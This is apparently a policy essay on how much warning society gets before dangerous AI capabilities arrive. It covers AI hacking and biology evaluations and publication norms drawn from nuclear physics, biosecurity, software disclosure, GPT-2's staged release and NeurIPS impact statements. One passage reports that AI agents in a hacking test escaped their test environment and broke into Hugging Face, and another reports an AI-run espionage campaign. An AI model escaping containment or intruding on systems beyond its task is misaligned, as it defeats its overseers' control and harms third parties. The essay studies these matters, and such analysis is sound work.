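AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, gave one of the first clear public signs that models were getting better at hacking. They could complete half of the hacking tasks suited to someone with at most a few years' experience, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI warned that its next models might be able to produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws. Particle News reported that OpenAI's models had raised their scores on hacking competitions from 27% in August to 76% in November.

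AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can finish on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could be expected to succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Tasks would become 2.8 times as long in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 times as long at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends in the spring.

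The estimates are rough because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just over a third of all its tasks. By spring the best models solved nearly all the longest tasks, so the test could barely measure those models. AISI also limited how much text each model could process in an attempt, which made the models look weaker than they were.

That limit matters for anyone who wants to use a capability as a trigger. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated networks. Their performance rose as they were given more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A model may therefore fall below a threshold with little computing power and pass it with more. It may also improve before release. An early version of Mythos Preview completed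 AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and a later version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

OpenAI grades hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, a set of danger levels and responses that it first published in December 2023. It first treated a model as "High" in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could not rule out the top level, "Critical", for an unreleased model called Astra. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

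- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra qualified. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as its browser opened a particular file. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It then released Astra widely but restricted the most advanced hacking functions to approved users.

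Outside testers broadly agreed about the size of the jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a set of challenges on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier.

AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

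The test was easier than a real break-in in some respects, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained. Nobody was watching the network and responding, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. But it called the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

AI had been attacking real networks for some time by then. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a large espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. In July 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it has a reason to sound alarmed, but OpenAI also acknowledges the Hugging Face incident.

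### Biology

The evidence on biology is much less clear. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off.

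Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have.

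Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out a considerable effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

Anthropic has since judged newer models to be more dangerous. It has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher threshold for help with new weapons of these kinds. In its system card of September 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capabilities in advance.

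These judgements are consistent with the trial, because Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the models that Hong and colleagues tested, and Anthropic applies its lower threshold without waiting for proof of danger. Neither the trial nor the judgements show whether a novice with a current model could make a weapon. The trial also left out trained biologists, who might get more from the same model because they would notice a wrong sequence.

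### How much warning the public had

Here, a clear sign of a danger means the first public test result or announcement that would have justified starting work on a norm for it. The estimates below depend on this definition.

| Capability | Clear public sign | Arrival | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a weakly defended test network unaided | OpenAI's warning, late 2025 | April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
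| Attacking well-protected systems unaided | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | By September 2026 | About 5 months |
| Building complete attacks with a model anyone can download | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | About 4 months |
| Disguising toxins from DNA screening | Microsoft's paper, October 2025 | By the end of 2024 | None |
| Helping a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic's stricter protections, May 2025 | Unproven | More than 18 months so far |

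The warning about hacking was eight years if it is counted from 2018, when Brundage and colleagues discussed AI for hacking. But their report was as consistent with the capability arriving in 2020 as in 2040, so it gave nobody a reason to start preparing in a particular year. If only a formal statement by the developer counts, the warning was 25 days, from 7 August, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical, to 1 September, when it confirmed it.

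The public had almost no time to prepare for voice-cloning scams. They were still only a possibility when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote in 2019, and Shevlane and Dafoe cited a real case the following year.

Laboratories and government testers often see signs of harmful capabilities before the public does. AISI did not publish its February estimate of the faster doubling time until about May, by which time Mythos Preview had already outpaced it. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and published the result two weeks after OpenAI released the model. Microsoft's protein team and the AI companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 also knew their results before the public did. Some of these delays were sensible, but a field that relies on published results will start its work late, possibly after the capability has arrived.

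OpenAI's August announcement shows that a company can warn the public more quickly. OpenAI had seen the worrying results over the previous few days, reached its conclusion one evening and told the public the next day. If other laboratories did the same, everyone else would gain whatever time now passes between an internal test and a release.

Five months of warning is much less than the year assumed in the earlier worked example. If the warning lasts six months, the other numbers stay the same, and the capability is three years away, the total burden is 60 units for waiting, 25 for building the whole norm, and 28.7 for writing a draft that leaves a year's work. The draft had the smallest burden with a full year of warning, but with only six months the field would finish it six months late. If the capability is twenty years away, the draft still has the smallest burden, at 55.6 units against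 60 for waiting and 78 for building the whole norm.

### Whether the danger was near

In hacking, the harmful capability arrived in 2026 with Mythos Preview, about seven years after the 2019 papers. A three-year project begun in 2019 would have finished around 2022, four years before it was needed, while one begun after the signs of late 2025 would have had only a few months. So nobody needed to hurry in 2019, but waiting for a clear sign would still have been a mistake.

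People still disagree about how much damage this ability will do. Success on an unwatched network doesn't show that a model can evade a competent security team, as many attacks will have to. AISI plans to test models separately from outside a network and from a foothold within it, which will correct for the accidental head start. Running the same test with human defenders responding, and repeating it with each new model, would be more useful. If models kept succeeding, it would be hard to argue that good defences make access restrictions unnecessary.

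It is also unclear whether progress will stay this fast. In the spring AISI couldn't tell whether the latest models marked an isolated jump or the start of a new trend. By December it had raised its forecasts several times and saw no evidence of a slowdown.

The question of 2019 is still open in biology. Another trial like Hong's with current models would do most to answer it, but it would have to be larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. Measuring how far each person gets would take fewer participants, because nearly everyone would contribute some information. The results would also have to come out faster. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the month OpenAI first rated a model High for hacking.

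## What biology, nuclear physics and computer security show

The worked example assumed that a field needs three years to build a publication norm. Physicists, biologists and computer-security researchers have all built such norms, and their history gives some idea of how realistic that assumption is. It also shows whether they started before the danger was clear, what drawbacks the norms had, and whether people followed them. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked to the same three fields for lessons for AI labs. They considered the fields' norms more mature than AI's, but "still imperfect and limited".

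### Fission, 1935 to 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard started worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, more than five years before anyone split a uranium atom. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes Szilard's 1935 proposal that scientists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Szilard expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". The leading British physicists found secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he was then considering.

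News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's new plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was studying whether fission releases neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. He told Joliot that he would send a cable if the New York physicists agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that probably every nuclear laboratory was working on fission, but he did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's group published its finding in March that fission does release neutrons.

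The cable finally went out on 31 March with a more careful plan. Laboratories would still send their papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Wasil and colleagues recommend something similar for AI labs, a private repository that records when each finding was made.

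Szilard's group nearly succeeded. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the secret could be kept. A rival team in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. The group had also enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States.

Joliot refused to join the secrecy plan. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he and his colleagues feared losing credit, and with it funding for nuclear power research, to rivals who kept publishing. A press release had also wrongly reported that an American team had beaten them to their result. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they could hardly believe everyone would keep to it. Weart thought a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

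One French laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the plan to withhold results. On 22 April *Nature* published the laboratory's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. German scientists wrote to their War Office and education ministry, and a British physicist decided to warn his own government.

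American physicists tried again to withhold sensitive research in 1940, after war broke out in Europe. The government's uranium committee would not impose censorship, but an admiral suggested that the scientists could censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design. A senior colleague persuaded Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good reactor material.

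In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on the first step towards making plutonium. The researchers had not seen the connection with fission, and scientists from as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors and offering to have a committee read fission papers before publication. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

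The secrecy about carbon may have mattered a good deal. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and switched to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Publishing Fermi's figure might have corrected their mistake, and Weart thought it "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. But the benefit of secrecy depended on that mistake, which nobody in America could have counted on.

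The censorship took about seventeen months to set up after the news of fission, and by then the danger was obvious. Szilard's experience still supports designing norms early, even though his attempt in 1939 failed. He had the physics wrong in 1935, but his plan dealt with who should receive results, so he could reuse most of it in 1939. He improved it as people objected, first by protecting credit for discoveries and then by proposing extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. His main problem in 1939 was that he lacked the backing of people Joliot trusted and had little time to get it.

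AI researchers would find this hard to copy. Only a few laboratories could do the crucial fission experiments, one editor could watch most of the American literature, and the physicists shared an enemy. An AI researcher can post a paper or a model online without asking any editor. But people at any AI company would recognize Joliot's worries about rivals and funding.

### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s biologists stopped some experiments before anyone knew whether they were dangerous. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. *Trust in Science* describes how a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University called in July 1974 for a pause on two types of experiment. One put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that can copy itself. The other combined such DNA with DNA from animal viruses,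 including viruses that cause cancer.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal rules in 1976.

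The rules proved stricter than necessary. Further experiments did not produce the feared diseases, and NIH relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s. The field's caution had led to a seven-month pause and several years of unnecessary precautions. Two of the organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), nevertheless saw the conference in *The recombinant DNA controversy* as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. As organisers they were not neutral, but the field did flourish.

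The framework lasted much longer than the original precautions. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing the guidelines, which were about fifty years old. The draft would extend coverage to all biohazards, remove some administrative requirements for low-risk work, and strengthen the biosafety committees that review experiments at each institution.

Asilomar, a popular model for AI, dealt with how to do experiments safely and hardly at all with what to publish. Its participants were worried about accidents. Governments dealt with deliberate misuse separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect only a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). A biologist can also keep bacteria behind a sealed door and destroy them afterwards, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands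 of people have downloaded. NIH could make its guidelines a condition of funding, but that gives it little hold over a company that pays for its own research.

### An advisory board meets its first hard case

When two alarming flu papers arrived in autumn 2011, the United States already had a board to consider them, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, and a written framework for weighing their risks. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1, a bird flu, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which are commonly used to study how flu might spread among people. The board recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Only selected scientists would receive those details, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

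Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that *Nature* and *Science* had agreed in principle to redact the papers if the US government developed a mechanism for handling the missing information. The government still had not done so when the board met again in March 2012.

After receiving revised manuscripts, unpublished data and a classified briefing, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some corrections. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone misuse the research soon, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details might help countries monitor outbreaks, and that withholding them could damage international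 cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper gave directly usable information, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of it soon.

A board that changes its advice when it sees new evidence hasn't necessarily failed. The worse problem was that the board's preferred option, sharing sensitive information with people who had a legitimate use for it, required a system that didn't exist. Both sides agreed there was a "critical need" for one. The government had decided who would give advice, but not who would hold the withheld details or vet the people asking for them.

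American law also made it difficult to compromise between open publication and secrecy. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), government policy was to leave federally funded research unrestricted unless it was classified or a statute applied. Published research was exempt from export controls, but scientists who voluntarily accepted limits on sharing their results could make those results subject to the controls. A cautious team might therefore have found it harder to share data with foreign colleagues than a team that published everything.

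Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies that the journal decided in 2012, as a general policy, not to redact key findings or limit them to selected recipients. He asked who would hold the data, who would choose the recipients, and how a university could keep the information confidential. Microsoft and *Science* answered these questions for the protein research in October 2025, nearly fourteen years after the board first recommended redaction.

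Partnership on AI has suggested a board for AI similar to the one for biosecurity, but it would need to handle a much larger workload. The biosecurity board reviewed six manuscripts between 2004 and 2017, so its members could study each one closely, which they could not do for thousands of software flaws.

### American rules since 2012

The board thought the government should identify dangerous projects early, before anyone had written a paper. The government issued a policy for this while the board was meeting. Aftergood (2012), in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*, reported that the policy covered work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, and that a review could lead to classification or the loss of funding.

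Dangerous research could easily fall outside the list. Partnership on AI recalls that in 2018 a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox despite fears that it could help someone recreate smallpox. Horsepox was not among the 15 agents, and the team had worked in Canada with company funding. Experts told the National Academies that the rules were also too broad, because plenty of research on the listed agents was harmless.

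The government added rules for research institutions in 2014 and paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or microbe new properties. In 2017 it set up a new system for reviewing the riskiest proposals. Reason (2025) reported critics' complaints that these measures did little to restrain research. The review panel saw only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

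A broader policy followed in 2024, but the government "quickly rescinded" it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a notice from 18 June 2025 on terminating or suspending such projects. The order also gave agencies 120 days to write a replacement policy, which took more than fourteen months.

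On 20 July the United States Government (2026) replaced all earlier rules with a ban on federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research. These include making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if this could have serious consequences for society. A single independent body will review borderline proposals, ideally within 90 days. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy defines dangerous research by its possible results and no longer depends on a list of agents.

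The policy's requirements on publishing are mild. Authors have to describe their precautions if a journal asks, and some projects may have to warn a publisher before submitting a manuscript. Journals "should consider" setting up their own review procedures. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* adds that the policy isn't meant to stop researchers from publishing. After fourteen years of rules, the United States has much stricter controls on which experiments it funds than on what people publish about them.

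The ban also exempts purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign organisation or country of concern. So it probably would not have covered Microsoft's work on disguised toxins, the kind of biological research that AI makes easier. A group of officials will monitor developments in AI and biology, and the government must review the policy at least every four years.

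The main harm is to research that may not be very dangerous. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the new policy might be too loose or too strict in practice. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quoted an officer of the American Society for Microbiology who would have preferred investment in safer facilities and training.

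### How software researchers settled on deadlines

Computer security began to organise after a disaster. In November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Their operators had no established way to warn one another. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency had funded a response centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University.

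CERT also took reports of software flaws and passed them to the companies responsible. It generally published nothing until a fix was ready, and some companies were slow to produce one. Frustrated researchers began posting full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. This pressured companies, but it also helped attackers. In 2000 CERT adopted a compromise, under which it would normally publish 45 days after a report whether or not the company had fixed the flaw.

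Starting in 2014, Google's Project Zero popularized a 90-day disclosure deadline, though Project Zero and Anthropic have both since announced shorter ones. The norm leaves users exposed if the deadline passes before a patch is ready.

Coordinated disclosure in computer security has lasted, probably because it does not need everyone's cooperation. A researcher who finds a flaw can set a disclosure deadline alone, and if someone else publishes a different flaw too early, that does little to undermine the arrangement. Szilard's plan to withhold fission research was much more fragile, since one group's publication could reveal what all the others were trying to hide.

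### When there is nobody to notify

Coordinated disclosure works because a software flaw normally has an owner who can fix it, but many AI capabilities have no such owner. A lab that learned to make perfectly convincing fake video could tell researchers who detect fakes, though Partnership on AI saw several difficulties with this. Anyone can claim to be such a researcher, checking those claims takes time, and the people turned away might accuse the lab of gatekeeping. The lab might also have to reveal that the technique exists to find out who could help.

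Whether researchers can warn the right people privately depends on the capability. Microsoft could warn DNA synthesis companies, and banks and telephone companies can address part of the voice cloning problem. Readers most need the warning about machine-written propaganda, and warning all of them amounts to publishing.

Even software with an owner doesn't always get fixed, as the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows. Labs have also applied disclosure norms to the cryptographic weaknesses their models found in 2026, although repairing a widely used encryption method involves many more people than repairing one program.

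CERT solved a small part of this problem for software by looking for the right company when a researcher didn't know whom to contact. An equivalent office for AI could keep a list of people at banks, hospitals, telephone companies and government agencies who had agreed to receive confidential warnings. This would help defend against voice cloning and attacks on power systems, but it would help much less against propaganda, because nobody on the list could fix that problem.

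### Build time and fit

How long each field took to build its norms depends heavily on where one starts counting. The table covers the time from the event that made people take the problem seriously until they had a working arrangement or a formal policy.

| Norm | Start | End | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship of fission papers | News of fission, January 1939 | Breit's committee, mid-1940 | About 17 months |
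| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Call for a pause, July 1974 | NIH rules, 1976 | About 2 years |
| US policy on dual-use biology | Anthrax attacks, autumn 2001 | First policy, March 2012 | More than 10 years |
| CERT's disclosure deadline | Morris worm, November 1988 | 45-day rule, 2000 | About 12 years |
| Controlled access to hazardous biological data | Advice to redact flu papers, late 2011 | Microsoft's arrangement, October 2025 | Nearly 14 years |

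The two quick norms came from small communities whose leading members knew one another. The slower ones needed companies, journals, governments and strangers to cooperate, as a norm for AI would. A full system of controlled access to AI research would therefore probably take more than three years, although later teams could copy Microsoft's arrangement.

A longer build time strengthens the case for starting early. Suppose a norm takes twelve years to build instead of three, and the other numbers in the worked example stay the same. If the dangerous capability is twenty years away, a field that waits for a year's warning will have no norm for the first eleven years after the capability arrives. An early norm with only a 20% chance of fitting would then avert 44 units of harm on average, against 28 units for upkeep and expected rebuilding. Preparing early would therefore have a net benefit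 of 16 units, compared with a net loss of 20 when the norm took three years to build.

That calculation probably exaggerates the advantage, because the long build times include years in which nobody was trying very hard. Breit showed how quickly people can act once they agree that they must, but he was only asking editors to hold papers back. The biosecurity board also reached its first recommendation within months, then found that nobody could carry it out.

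The specific rules went out of date sooner than the institutions. NIH relaxed its DNA precautions within a few years, the list of 15 agents omitted horsepox, and disclosure deadlines are still changing. NIH's biosafety committees and CERT have lasted for decades. The chance that a norm will still fit when the danger arrives is therefore better estimated separately for each of its parts. It is fairly low for a list of forbidden results and much higher for a group of reviewers or a channel for confidential warnings.

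These cases may make setting norms look easier than it is, because historians have more to write about when scientists agree. Szilard's first attempt, in 1935, is well documented largely because he later had some success.

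## What AI's own trials since 2019 showed

AI researchers have run trials of their own since 2019. OpenAI released one language model in stages, and the NeurIPS conference required authors to write about the consequences of their work. Both trials began years before AI could break into a well-defended network, so they are fair tests of what drawbacks early norms have, how long they last and whether they change anything.

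### GPT-2 in four instalments

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It published the smallest first and held back the other three because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

| 2019 | Model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement and a research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, and a first attempt at a detector |
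| August | 774 million | A report, and a template for legal agreements with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

OpenAI planned to learn from each release before deciding on the next. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described its monitoring in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, where people often plan campaigns openly. They also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. They divided possible wrongdoers into people with few skills, people who could program a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states.

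OpenAI found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage, and the discussion had declined by May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that any of them were writing code. It admitted that it couldn't observe well-funded groups, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

This evidence was weaker than nine months of monitoring might suggest, because people on the forums didn't have the version OpenAI was most worried about. Monitoring them could reveal something about misuse of the smaller versions, but very little about that one. For that version, OpenAI relied on four research partners with early access.

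Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the next largest 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism found a reason for caution when they retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

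OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the text the largest model wrote. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose that one in 100 posts on a forum comes from a machine and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 posts by real people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 10.

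In November OpenAI knew that people could adapt the model for propaganda and that detection wasn't good enough to rely on. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing the model may well have been right, but by then withholding it achieved little.

### The copies

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, a student in Munich named Connor Leahy, intended to publish his copy of the full model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Crootof reported that Leahy held it back to help establish norms for responsible release. Two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their copy that month, partly to show that it could be done. By November other groups had released larger language models than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged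 release.

The staged release therefore worked as a barrier for about six months, close to the lead that the best closed models had in 2026. It might have ended sooner if Leahy had gone ahead. His restraint is some of the best evidence that a norm can influence people whom nobody can compel, but Gokaslan and Cohen's decision shows that this helps little if one group disagrees.

The company AI21 Labs also released only a limited version of its text generator, with 345 million parameters, on the grounds that this matched the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. OpenAI's limit had become a reference point for others. But a limit of this kind rises whenever anyone publishes a larger model, so it can only slow a field down.

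The trial was more informative about administration. OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each partner before sharing the model, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone. They suggested vetting people once and giving them access to several models on the same terms. They had also been largely unable to find out how far other labs had got in copying the model, because discussing this meant being candid about unreleased products and it was often unclear whom to ask. They recommended that labs set up channels for such conversations.

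OpenAI probably could not have learned this just by thinking about it, and the drawbacks were small, mainly staff time and a delay of up to nine months for researchers who wanted the larger models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate" the evidence. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released GROVER in stages, applauded the gradual process but doubted that it had needed so much fanfare.

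### What researchers said they would accept

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers what they thought about publication while OpenAI was still holding back its largest model. They wrote to 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

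Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review of work that might do harm, though only 20% agreed strongly. The survey described such review as a strong norm of holding "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethics of publishing. It did not cover whether anyone should be able to stop a paper, or how much time respondents would give up for the discussions.

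Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work, with each person seeing three of seven items. While 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most respondents thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, data and models, and academics did not differ significantly from people in industry.

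These answers suggest that the openness norm is less strict than it seemed during the row over GPT-2. OpenAI had published a paper about its methods but withheld a trained model, which is roughly the kind of decision most respondents thought researchers had some discretion over. But respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics, and they were cited less often. Agreeing with a survey question is also easy. The following year, NeurIPS saw how researchers responded to a norm that gave them extra work.

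### A paragraph on every paper

For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required all authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering good and bad consequences. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate group of ethics reviewers. The instructions were short and somewhat contradictory. NeurIPS told authors on one page that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned on another that it might reject papers on ethical grounds, as it eventually did with four.

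Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most of those had spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and over 75% believed that reviewers had ignored it. Nearly 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued being made to think about broader impact. The survey was small and open to anyone who saw it online, so it is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one was.

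It does give some idea of how much time compulsory risk statements would take. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full papers that year, close to the 10,000 in the earlier example, but most authors seem to have spent less than the two hours assumed there.

Two studies examined what authors wrote. One of them, *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and the shortest read "Not applicable". About 10% of authors, and 25% of theorists, in effect declined to write one, as the instructions allowed. Statements averaged 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", although counting words is a crude way to measure attitudes.

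For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 statements in random order and grouped their contents into themes. They stopped when further statements added little new.

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
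| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 6% |
| Media, mostly misinformation | 6% |

Deliberate misuse, the main concern of publication norms, was a fairly minor topic in the statements that Ashurst and colleagues collected. Some authors mentioned that malicious people could use their work, but the word "malicious" appears only 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements used it, though authors may have described misuse in other words.

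Some authors argued that their paper only improved on existing methods and so was unlikely to help anyone do harm. This may be true of nearly every paper taken alone, so a norm under which authors assess each paper separately won't catch a danger that builds up over fifty of them.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. OpenAI had just spent most of a year studying how people might misuse a language model, which may have helped. OpenAI also had more people available to work on the statement than a graduate student would.

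### From statement to checklist

The separate statement was compulsory for one year. The 2021 programme chairs then replaced it with a list of questions about reproducibility, research ethics and social impact. They explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. One question was whether authors had discussed potential negative effects. Authors could answer no without being rejected for it, and the chairs told reviewers to reward people for being frank about risks.

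The 2020 statement had not counted towards the page limit, but under the new arrangement a discussion of harms did. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but Ashurst and colleagues noted that authors could use it for anything.

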